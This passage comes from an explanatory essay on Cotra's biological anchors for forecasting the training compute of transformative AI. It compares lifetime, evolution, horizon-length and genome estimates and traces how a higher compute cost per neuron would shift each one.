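Developers have since used far more than a lifetime's compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, or about 20 lifetimes, and that Grok 4, the largest run it gives a figure for, took about 5e26. Only outside estimates exist for the leading models of 2026. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks about 1e27 FLOP is reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos model. The calculation assumes 300 megawatts of chips (200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium 2s) running for three months at 40% of full speed, which gives 1.3e27. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure for 2026 and expects 2e28 by 2028. At 1e24 per lifetime, 1.3e27 is 1,300 lifetimes, slightly more than Cotra's original median. The comparison shows that one lifetime's compute wasn't enough with the algorithms of the early 2020s, since models trained with that much fell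 well short of human abilities, but it can't show how much a better algorithm would need. It also depends on the rate assumed for the brain, because at 1e18 FLOP/s the 2026 figure is only about one lifetime. Training compute usually means the final run, which Epoch AI says took only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Ability also depends on more than compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

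### The case for a higher weight

Cotra's 5% applies to the architectures and algorithms of 2020, plus a few years of work on them, not to the chance that researchers will ever find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as the brain. Her model accounts for later improvements separately, by lowering the compute requirement over time. According to Epoch AI, she assumes that the requirement halves every two to three years until it reaches a limit. At that pace, it would take 27 to 40 years to fall from 1e28 to 1e24 FLOP, if the limit allowed it to fall that far.

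Someone who thinks researchers could discover a brain-like algorithm would expect a faster drop. The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, and the size of the human genome limits how complicated its starting instructions can be. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, which has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain's design and whatever a baby knows at birth.

On this view, much of Cotra's case for 1,000 lifetimes is about a shortcoming of current methods. GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed far more experience than a person because of how they learned, and a brain-like algorithm might not. The economic objection is also somewhat weaker. Companies could afford 1e24 FLOP in 2020, but they couldn't use it to run an algorithm that nobody had discovered. The absence of such a model is good evidence that existing methods weren't enough, but much weaker evidence that no efficient method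 exists.

Knowing that an algorithm exists doesn't make it easy to find. Neuroscientists don't know which learning rule the brain uses, and a short set of instructions can be very hard to discover among an enormous number of alternatives. If the lifetime hypothesis depends on a discovery, compute prices don't help much in predicting the date, because developers already have the compute and transformative AI would arrive whenever someone found the algorithm. Giving the hypothesis more weight makes early dates more likely but doesn't single out any year.

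Recent data suggest that AI training is improving faster than before. In November 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models, which measure how well they predict code they haven't seen (lower is better). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. This is some reason to doubt a forecast in which algorithms only improve slowly. But scores by release date can't be used to tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms rather than more compute or data, or whether models are getting closer to the efficiency of human learning.

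### How efficient learning could become

Lifetime compute can also measure how much room algorithms have to improve. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ask how far AI could advance through better software alone, once AI systems can do all the work of AI research.

They assume that training the first such system takes 1e28 FLOP, and that the system then does as much research per FLOP as a human expert's brain. A human expert reaches that level with 1e24 FLOP, so human learning is 10,000 times as efficient. They call this a very toy calculation, credit the argument to the researcher Carl Shulman, and say the gap could be between 100 and 1 million times.

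Human learning isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden guess how much more could come from each of several improvements:

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
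| Combining the strengths of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals, and synapses that can change only in response to what happens near them. Unlike a transformer, a brain also can't use the same weight in several places at once.

The largest gain comes from a result about language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best model by training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden apply this to the brain by counting each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as one token:

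1e14 synapses × 20 = 2e15 seconds of experience

That is more than 60 million years, and the brain gets about 30 years. If the same rule held for brains, a smaller network with more experience could do equally well with 10,000 to 100,000 times less training compute. But the brain may follow a completely different rule, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Counting a second of sight, sound and movement as one token is also a guess. If a second is worth thousands of tokens, the brain's shortage of data is much smaller.

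The gains in the table multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

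Most of the gains would come as greater ability for the same training compute. They don't mean that a developer could train a human-level system with 10 billion times less compute than a human lifetime, and the minimum for human-level ability may be much closer to what people use now. The range is speculative, and the largest improvement in training efficiency they cite is a factor of 100 over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

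A larger neuron multiplier narrows the estimated efficiency gap between AI training and human learning. If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s, a human lifetime takes 1e27 FLOP, and a system trained with 1e28 FLOP is only 10 times less efficient than a person, instead of 10,000 times. A forecaster who expects AI training to take a certain number of lifetimes would then have to raise the compute estimate by a factor of 1,000. One who uses human learning to judge how much algorithms could improve would have to lower the estimate of that part of the gap by the same factor.

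## The compute spent by evolution

Lifetime compute starts at birth, when evolution has already produced a brain that is good at learning. Evolution compute is the total computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons. If developers could get human-level AI only by repeating evolution on computers, a lifetime's compute would be far too little.

Moravec, the philosopher David Chalmers and others have argued that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this general argument needs no estimate of compute. It does need one if engineers plan to run evolution itself, using a program that creates many varied artificial creatures, tests them, and copies the best with small changes.

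### Cotra's calculation

Cotra multiplies three rough figures:

1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first ones probably appeared around the time animals split off from other complex life. That was about 600 million years ago, or 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16. The other two figures describe nematodes, which are mostly tiny roundworms. A blog post on wild animal numbers estimates their population at between 1e20 and 1e22. One nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses among its 302 neurons, so 1e4 FLOP/s allows a little more than one FLOP per synapse per second.

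The typical animal in this total is therefore a worm with a few hundred neurons. Humans add very little to the total. The 7 billion people alive in 2020 performed about 7e24 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's central rate, close to the nematodes' 1e25, but for almost all of evolutionary history there were few humans or none. *How many neurons are there?* (Ray 2017) uses a figure of about 1e11 people who have ever lived and assumes an average lifespan of 30 years. At 1e24 FLOP per lifetime, those people together performed 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total.

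Better counts of nematodes support Cotra's population figure of 1e21. In *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019) estimated from 6,759 soil samples that 4.4e20 nematodes live in the world's surface soils. Ray estimates that 9e19 tiny animals, most of them nematodes, live on the ocean floor. Together, these estimates come to about half of Cotra's figure.

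Ray also estimated the combined lifespan of all neurons that have ever existed at 1e32 to 7e32 neuron-years. Cotra's rate for a worm works out to 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Ray's range gives 1e41 to 7e41 FLOP, which agrees well with the estimate of 1e41, considering how rough both estimates are.

### An estimate based on insects

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects. They assumed 1e19 of them and gave each one the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, although most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which gave 1e25 neurons. Over a billion years, or 3e16 seconds, the total depends on how much compute it takes to simulate a neuron:

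| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2e6 | 4e47 |
| Many compartments | 1e9 to 1e10 | 3e50 to 3e51 |

The population and length of time are the same in every row, so the choice of neuron model alone changes the total by ten orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to do all this in one year. The upper figure matches the last row of the table, but the lower one seems to be a slip, since their own inputs give 1e34. Even 1e31 was 15 orders of magnitude beyond the fastest supercomputer of the time.

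Their total with very simple neurons is about 3,000 times Cotra's because they assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as much compute per neuron and three times as many seconds.

### How complex neurons would change the total

Evolution compute would rise tenfold if every neuron in every animal needed ten times as much compute. But the experiments that suggest a large neuron multiplier used models of pyramidal cells from rats and humans. Nematodes have no cortex, so those results leave their 1e41 FLOP unchanged. The results raise only the mammals' contribution, which hardly affects the total until it exceeds the nematodes'.

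To find that point, a forecaster needs the number of cortical neurons in all living mammals. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that species weighing less than a kilogram make up more than 95% of wild land mammals, and that two-thirds of the individuals are bats. A linkpost for the paper reports 55.8 billion bats and 25.9 billion rodents from the study's data, which implies about 84 billion wild land mammals. The study leaves out house mice and the two common species of rat, so 1e11 is a reasonable round number for the total.

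A mouse's cortex has about 1e7 neurons. If the average mammal is like a mouse:

1e11 mammals × 1e7 = 1e18 cortical neurons

Ray allows for up to 1e12 mammals and uses a rabbit, with about 5e8 neurons in its whole brain, as the typical one. If a fifth of those neurons are in the cortex, roughly as in humans, the result is 100 times higher:

1e12 mammals × 5e8 × 1/5 = 1e20 cortical neurons

Mammals have existed for about 200 million years, or 6e15 seconds. Nobody knows how many lived at any given time, so this calculation assumes that the number was always the same. At 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, Carlsmith's central figure, their cortical neurons have performed:

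1e18 × 1e4 × 6e15 = 6e37 FLOP, using the mouse

1e20 × 1e4 × 6e15 = 6e39 FLOP, using the rabbit

Dividing the nematodes' 1e41 by these figures gives the crossover. Mammals overtake nematodes at a neuron multiplier of about 1,700 if they are like mice, and about 17 if they are like rabbits. The table adds the two groups together at three different rates:

| FLOP/s per cortical neuron | Neuron multiplier | Total FLOP (mouse) | Total FLOP (rabbit) |
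|---|---|---|---|
| 1e4, Carlsmith's central figure | 1 | 1e41 | 1.1e41 |
| 1.1e7, smallest Branch-ELM | 1,100 | 1.7e41 | 7e42 |
| 2e10, seven-layer network | 2 million | 1e44 | 1e46 |

At 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, the multiplier is more than six orders of magnitude, but the total rises by only three to five, because the first factor of 17 to 1,700 just brings the mammals' compute up to the worms'. With the much smaller network that fits the same cell equally well, the total might not even double.

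Most of the increase comes from bats, rodents and other small mammals. All the people who have ever lived would have performed about 3e40 FLOP even at 2e10 FLOP/s per cortical neuron, which is less than the nematodes' total.

These results depend on nematodes dominating the total, which is uncertain. Ray found that nematodes, fish and land arthropods (mostly springtails and mites) each have very roughly 1e23 neurons. Fish therefore have at least 80 times as many neurons as wild mammals. If a fish neuron took 1e4 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith's figure implies for a human one, fish would have performed between 5e42 and 2e43 FLOP, or 50 to 200 times Cotra's total, without any neuron multiplier. For the fish total to stay below 1e41 FLOP, fish neurons would have to average less than about 60 to 200 FLOP/s. The fish neuron count is also uncertain, because Ray had to base nearly all of it on the brain of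 one species, the zebrafish. If fish do dominate, finding that mammal neurons are complex would raise the total by even less, while finding the same for vertebrate neurons in general would raise it almost in proportion.

How the worms' neurons are modeled could matter just as much. One FLOP per synapse per second suits a neuron that fires about once a second, but many nematode neurons signal through gradual changes in voltage. A program that updated all 7,500 synapses every millisecond would need 7.5e6 FLOP/s per worm, which would raise the total to about 8e43. Running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every worm neuron would raise it to about 4e45. Modeling complex dendrites would add much less. A worm neuron has only about 25 synapses on average, so by Carlsmith's branching-tree argument, dendrites could multiply the compute it needs by at most nine.

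### The cost of an environment

In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere objects that a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate both the animals' brains and their surroundings, because neurons respond to what an animal sees, smells and touches. Similarly, a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

It is hard to say how detailed the surroundings would need to be. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5e11 FLOP/s, but that an Earth-sized planet with a realistic atmosphere might be too much for any supercomputer. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5e27 FLOP, and running the hardware for one global atmosphere simulation takes about 4e29. Both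 are less than a hundred-billionth of 1e41.

Simulating the environment for evolution could take far more compute than those programs use, because it would have to support 1e21 animals, each needing a body, food, and something to sense. Cotra's calculation assigns 1e4 FLOP/s to each worm's nervous system, so using another 1e4 FLOP/s for its body and surroundings would double the total. Giving every worm its own copy of Minecraft would raise the total to about 5e48 FLOP. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, said that an environment requiring 10% as much compute as the neurons would be within the model's margin of error, while one requiring 1e10 times as much would be a disaster for the model.

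At the extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger's estimate of 1e60 FLOP for simulating people, other organisms and their environment atom by atom. The estimate assumes only one FLOP per atom per second, probably far too few for a real molecular simulation.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one closest to nature. Engineers could design a simpler one that rewards abstract reasoning and problem-solving instead of fast instincts or sharp eyesight. AI programs already learn in simple games and in worlds made only of mathematical symbols. A good test of these abilities might take far less compute than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to produce intelligence, but it doesn't help estimate how much compute an exact rerun of evolution would take.

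### Estimates based on energy

Another approach ignores animals and starts with the energy available on Earth. The researcher Ege Erdil took the Earth's energy budget as 4e24 joules a year and used Landauer's principle to convert it into computation. Ahuja and Schmidt set out the steps. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, that much energy could erase about 1e47 bits a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

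- two to three orders of magnitude because one FLOP probably erases 100 to 1,000 bits
- four to five because real systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum
- two to three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin

This leaves about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of living things. They got 6e40 FLOP using the human brain's FLOP per unit of energy, and 2e40 using the energy consumption of the whole body instead. They regard both as upper limits because the average organism probably computes less efficiently than a person does. Given how rough the inputs are, these figures are effectively the same as Cotra's 1e41.

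The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 4e24 joules a year for a billion years would power 2e47 FLOP. A limit of 6e40 FLOP therefore requires that only about one joule in 3 million went into computation, and a larger share would raise the limit.

The estimates also depend on the brain's FLOP/s, so they are not an independent check on how much compute neurons require. If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s on the same 20 watts, the limit of 6e40 FLOP becomes 6e43. Erdil's version avoids this problem because it doesn't use a figure for the brain, but its deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, and most of them are guesses.

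### Searching more efficiently than natural selection

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that much selection goes into things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could avoid most of this waste, and could set their creatures steadily harder tests so that progress doesn't stall.

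Cotra adds that populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Luck also affects which animals survive, so a well-designed test would identify good brains more reliably than survival in the wild does.

Much of the total also went into animals that are not human ancestors. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and nematodes descend from it too. So for nearly all of the time that Cotra counts, nematodes have been on a separate branch from humans, and their compute went into nematode evolution.

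Nobody knows how much compute engineers could save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Whether anyone could ever run such a search depends on the saving, and their range is too wide to settle the question.

Existing AI is some evidence that AI training can need far less compute than evolution did. Cotra notes that AlphaStar's training used less compute than all the world's nervous systems use in a second. If AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. The comparison is more striking for a leading model of 2026, whose estimated 1.3e27 FLOP equals about two minutes of evolution at 1e25 FLOP/s. Such models benefit from evolution's results without repeating its computation, because they learn partly from text that people wrote, but future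 developers can use that text too.

Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, gives a reason to expect smaller savings. Evolution explored a huge variety of brain designs, including ones with complicated feedback connections and wiring that changes during an animal's life. The neural networks of 2020 varied much less. If general intelligence depends on a design outside the range that researchers are exploring, they won't find it by training more efficiently within that range.

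### Could evolution have been lucky?

The evolution of human intelligence on Earth doesn't show that evolution usually produces it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 1e1000 planets with life. Anyone who wondered how hard it was to evolve would still live on a planet where it had appeared. This is an observer selection effect, in which the evidence people can see depends on their existing to see it. If Earth was extremely lucky, rerunning its history once would probably not produce intelligence, and 1e41 FLOP would be too low an estimate of the compute needed.

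Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. Ten people wake up in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand do if it lands tails. Suppose you wake up and find that your room number is between 1 and 10.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone in the rooms. A low room number is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so seeing one should make you about 99% confident of heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see your room number. A low number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which leaves you at 50%.

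The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. This support is so strong that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, which Shulman and Bostrom recognise many people will find objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption, if we treat ourselves as randomly drawn from all evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about how likely intelligence was to evolve.

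Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in distant relatives, so other species can still provide evidence about how much luck intelligence took to evolve. Octopuses, crows and elephants each developed complex learning and tool use separately from humans. Humans last shared an ancestor with crows about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago. This suggests that evolving a clever animal from a simple worm didn't take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the evolution of humans from clever animals, or of nervous systems, which all these animals inherited from the same worm.

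Erdil estimated the size of the effect using a model by Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one in 1e20 planets. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he concluded that the correction is probably at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise the compute estimate from 1e41 to 1e47. The correction is far smaller than a factor of 1e20 because running many separate searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. It could also be zero if the important abilities all appeared in the last 10 million years, because Hanson's model puts the very unlikely steps about 300 million years apart on average, so that period probably contained none.

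### Why 1e41 is a loose upper bound

Evolution produced human intelligence through a search with no foresight. A developer with enough compute to run the same search would have at least one method that had worked before, and any better method would need less compute. The compute used by evolution is therefore a natural upper bound on training compute. The true requirement could exceed this bound because simulating the environment might take more compute than running the brains, and because intelligence might have evolved on Earth by luck.

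Cotra estimates about a 10% chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take more compute than her evolution hypothesis predicts. She thinks 25% is defensible, but can't see how anyone would justify 50% or more.

Treating 1e41 as the most likely requirement takes a much stronger assumption, that everything researchers have learned about designing and training networks saves almost no compute compared with starting from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells and waiting for natural selection. Cotra doubts this, but her evolution hypothesis is centred on 1e41, with a long tail of lower values. She considered moving the centre down and decided against it, partly because she might have left something out. For example, simulating the DNA of the earliest animals might take more compute than simulating their few neurons.

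A higher compute estimate per neuron raises the upper bound but not the compute that a better method needs. If each cortical neuron takes 2e10 FLOP/s, repeating evolution would take between 1e44 and 1e46 FLOP instead of 1e41, but this doesn't change the requirement for another method that can train the same system with 1e30 FLOP.

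## How a higher cost per neuron moves a training forecast

Cotra gave most weight to a method that uses none of the four quantities on its own. It starts with the brain's FLOP/s, uses that to estimate the size of an artificial network that could match the brain, and then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. If neurons take more compute than expected, the estimate of training compute can rise both because the network needs more compute for each second of training and because it has to train for longer. With a neuron multiplier of 2 million, the longer training adds about six orders of magnitude, but it is doubtful that this increase belongs in the estimate.

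### From brain speed to training compute

The formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, in FLOP.
- H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience the model needs to get one useful signal about its performance.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that convert the number of parameters into the number of signals the model needs. In a worked example, Cotra uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, based on how data requirements have grown with the size of existing models.

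A second of experience is the amount of data a person takes in during one second, however fast a computer processes it. Epoch AI explains that this is about three or four words for a language model. A model that used 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s to read 1,000 times as fast would use the same compute per second of experience as the brain.

Cotra tried the formula on a fairly small problem, training a model to pick up unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. People take hours to learn a game well, so she set H to one hour. She guessed that the model could be smaller than a mouse's brain but would have to be larger than a bee's, with at least 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per second of experience:

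1e11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP

The model would need about 65 billion hours of play. At 2020 prices the training would have cost about $200 million, so Cotra was not surprised that nobody had done it. (Her report prints 1e11 in place of 3e9 in the last term, but only 3e9 gives her answer.)

For a transformative model, she set F at 1e16, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, to allow for artificial networks being less efficient than brains.

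She then estimated how many parameters a network with that F would have. In most networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 FLOP per input, and Cotra thinks 0.1 to 10 inputs per second would be enough. For comparison, people read about four words a second and react in about a quarter of a second, and an average synapse receives 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second for each parameter, so a network running at 1e16 FLOP/s could have anywhere from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. A network with fewer parameters needs less data, which gives researchers a reason to aim for the lower part of the range. Cotra settled on 3e14 parameters, or about one for every 33 FLOP/s. That parameter count is also within the usual estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain.

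With these values, the model needs about 6.5e14 signals, or roughly two per parameter. The total compute then depends on how much experience each signal requires.

### Horizon length

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while a model that spends years of experience writing a novel might get it only at the end.

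Long tasks don't always need long horizons. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five learned to win with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its skill at fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of Cotra's method, gives the example of a model that has learned to add a good next sentence and can write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly, without training on the longer task.

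Cotra expects long horizons mainly because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are much less efficient, so developers might have to train a model to be a good learner. Evolution selected animals for this ability over generations that lasted months or years. Similarly, a developer comparing two models might need to give each months of experience to see which learns better.

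Developers can also shorten the horizon by training a model to imitate experts, or by having people reward decisions that seem likely to succeed, much as parents praise a child for doing homework long before its benefits appear. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

If a model needs a mixture of short and long signals, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra gives a simple example in which a fixed share of the training data has a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

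Since she could not settle on one value, she made three estimates:

| Horizon | Range of H | Middle value | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

Cotra gave every part of the formula a range and took her medians from the combined distributions. Multiplying the middle values gives results 2 to 20 times higher than her medians.

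Even the short-horizon median is 10 million times the compute in a human lifetime. At 1e16 FLOP per second of experience, 1e31 FLOP covers 1e15 seconds, or a million 32-year lifetimes. In 2021, Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

H is the amount of experience behind each training signal, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. Alexander relies on task length in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* when he argues that the short-horizon estimate is ruled out because AI models can now do many tasks that take people hours, yet are not generally as capable as people. But language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word. If they can then work for hours, that may be evidence that skills learned over short horizons carry over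 to longer tasks, which would make the short-horizon estimate more plausible.

### Why the brain's FLOP/s counts twice

F and P are not independent. Cotra gets P by dividing F by about 33, so raising F tenfold also raises P tenfold. The model then needs 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as many training signals, and each second of experience takes ten times as much compute:

10 × 6.3 = 63 times the training compute

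Cotra rounds this to two orders of magnitude. DeepMind's later rule of about 20 tokens per parameter supports rounding up, because it makes data grow in proportion to model size, so α equals 1 and the increase is exactly 100-fold. Under that rule, a neuron multiplier is squared in the training forecast because it raises both model size and data.

The brain's FLOP/s does not affect all of Cotra's estimates in this way. The table lists her six anchors and the effect of a tenfold increase in the compute of human neurons:

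| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight | Effect of ten times more compute per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | About 10 times higher |
| Short horizon | 1e31 FLOP | 20% | About 100 times higher |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10% | About 10 times higher |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 FLOP | 30% | About 100 times higher |
| Long horizon | 1e38 FLOP | 15% | About 100 times higher |
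| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% | Little change if nematode neurons stay the same |
| None of these is enough | Not estimated | 10% | Not applicable |

The three network anchors have 65% of the weight. The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight of any anchor and is close to the middle of the combined estimate. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, removing all the other anchors barely changes the forecast, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. The forecast is therefore sensitive to whether the brain's FLOP/s should count twice.

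A high estimate of brain compute can lead to an enormous estimate of training compute. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) summarises Carlsmith's estimate as a range from 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s, up to six orders of magnitude above the value Cotra used, and notes that Carlsmith did not estimate training compute. Using the top of that range in Cotra's formula would raise training compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. But the summary overstates Carlsmith's estimate, because his main range ended at 1e17.

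Cotra's distribution for the model's size already allowed for errors of about three orders of magnitude on either side of the centre, so a multiplier of 1,100 is near the edge of what she considered. Evidence for that multiplier would move the centre, but a forecaster who also kept the full range above the new centre would count some of the same uncertainty twice.

### Do more complex neurons have more to learn?

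Cotra bases the link between F and P on the networks that researchers usually train, where more compute generally comes with more parameters. Extra computation inside a neuron might not follow this pattern. Cotra doesn't discuss this possibility, and the argument for it here is an inference from the experiments on single neurons.

A model needs data only to set the parameters it learns, so anything fixed before training needs no data, however much compute it takes to run. Suppose biology fixes the way each type of neuron turns its inputs into spikes (its response function), and each cell learns only the strengths of its own synapses. A developer could then use one response function for all the cells of a given type, so complicated dendrites would raise F, but P would still be roughly the number of synapses. Beniaguev and colleagues made a similar assumption about learning when they interpreted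 their seven-layer network.

The developer might not need to know the response functions in advance. The seven-layer network has about 10 million parameters. If the brain had 10,000 types of neuron and each type needed its own network of this size, these networks would add 1e11 shared parameters, less than a thousandth of Cotra's 3e14. Learning them along with everything else would take little extra data. Convolutional networks already share parameters this way. They apply the same weights to many parts of an image, so they perform far more FLOP per parameter than a simple network.

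If this is right, a neuron multiplier m should count only once:

training compute = (m × F) × H × K × P^α

Two experts Carlsmith consulted for his report, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) publishes, note that human neurons don't seem very different from those of much simpler animals. They suggest that evolution mostly adjusted and recombined simple parts instead of adding complex computation inside cells. They were arguing that neurons are fairly simple, but the same history offers some indirect support for the idea that a neuron inherits most of its response function rather than learning it.

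Even if every neuron had to learn its whole response function separately, squaring the multiplier would overstate the increase. The networks that researchers fitted to the layer 5 cell use each parameter 1,000 times a second, at 2 FLOP each time, which comes to 2,000 FLOP/s per parameter. Cotra assumes about 33. The fitted networks therefore do about 60 times as much computation with each parameter, and P rises 60 times less than F. With a multiplier of 1,100, P would rise about 18 times:

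1,100 × 18^0.8 ≈ 11,000 times the training compute

Squaring 1,100 would give about 1.2 million. Much of the multiplier comes from updating the neuron every millisecond, which takes compute but doesn't give the neuron more to learn.

The case for counting the multiplier twice is stronger if neurons change their response functions as they learn. If the brain learns partly by adjusting ion channels, as Kording suggests, each neuron has more to learn than its synaptic weights. The case is also stronger if developers have to match the brain with ordinary transformers, because a transformer that needed as many FLOP/s as all the detailed neurons together would probably have far more parameters too. But a transformer may be able to do the same tasks without matching what happens inside each neuron, in which case the forecast shouldn't count the multiplier at all.

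### The genome anchor

Cotra's genome anchor separates F from P by keeping F at 1e16 but setting the number of parameters to about 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution searched through compact genomes that contain instructions for growing a large brain, rather than directly through all possible large brains. The anchor is based on the idea that researchers might be able to do something similar.

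Cotra assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years, because a genome is tested over an animal's life. Her median estimate is 3e33 FLOP. The long-horizon network anchor uses the same F and typically a shorter horizon, but its estimate is about 30,000 times higher because it has far more parameters.

In the genome anchor, P comes from biology and doesn't change with the brain's FLOP/s. A multiplier of 1,100 would raise the median from 3e33 to about 3e36, and a multiplier of 2 million would raise it to 6e39.

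Cotra doubts that researchers could soon build a network that performs millions of FLOP per parameter at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If such designs were easy to find, developers would already be using them to save on training. Nobody knows whether current training methods could search through these designs successfully.

Cotra also checked the idea against the video game example. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If a model needed only one hour of play for each byte, training it would have cost a little over $2 million instead of $200 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn this way, and she took their limited success as substantial evidence against the anchor. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training needs long horizons, and gives it a weight of 10%.

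Cotra's first objection also applies to shared response functions. If F rises 1,100-fold and P stays at 3e14, the network performs about 37,000 FLOP/s per parameter, well above 1,000, the top of her range. With a multiplier of 2 million, it performs about 7e7 FLOP/s per parameter, more than the genome anchor requires. The difference from the genome anchor is that researchers can already measure and imitate a neuron's response to its inputs, at least in simulation, while nobody knows how to write a short set of instructions that grows into a brain.

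### Three multipliers compared

The table multiplies each quantity by three factors: 11, the upper limit from the branching-tree argument; about 1,100, from the smallest model that Spieler and colleagues fitted to the layer 5 cell; and about 2 million, from the seven-layer network. The results for input-output cost and the network formula are based on the assumptions that the extra computation helps with the brain's tasks and that no method requiring less computation could replace it.

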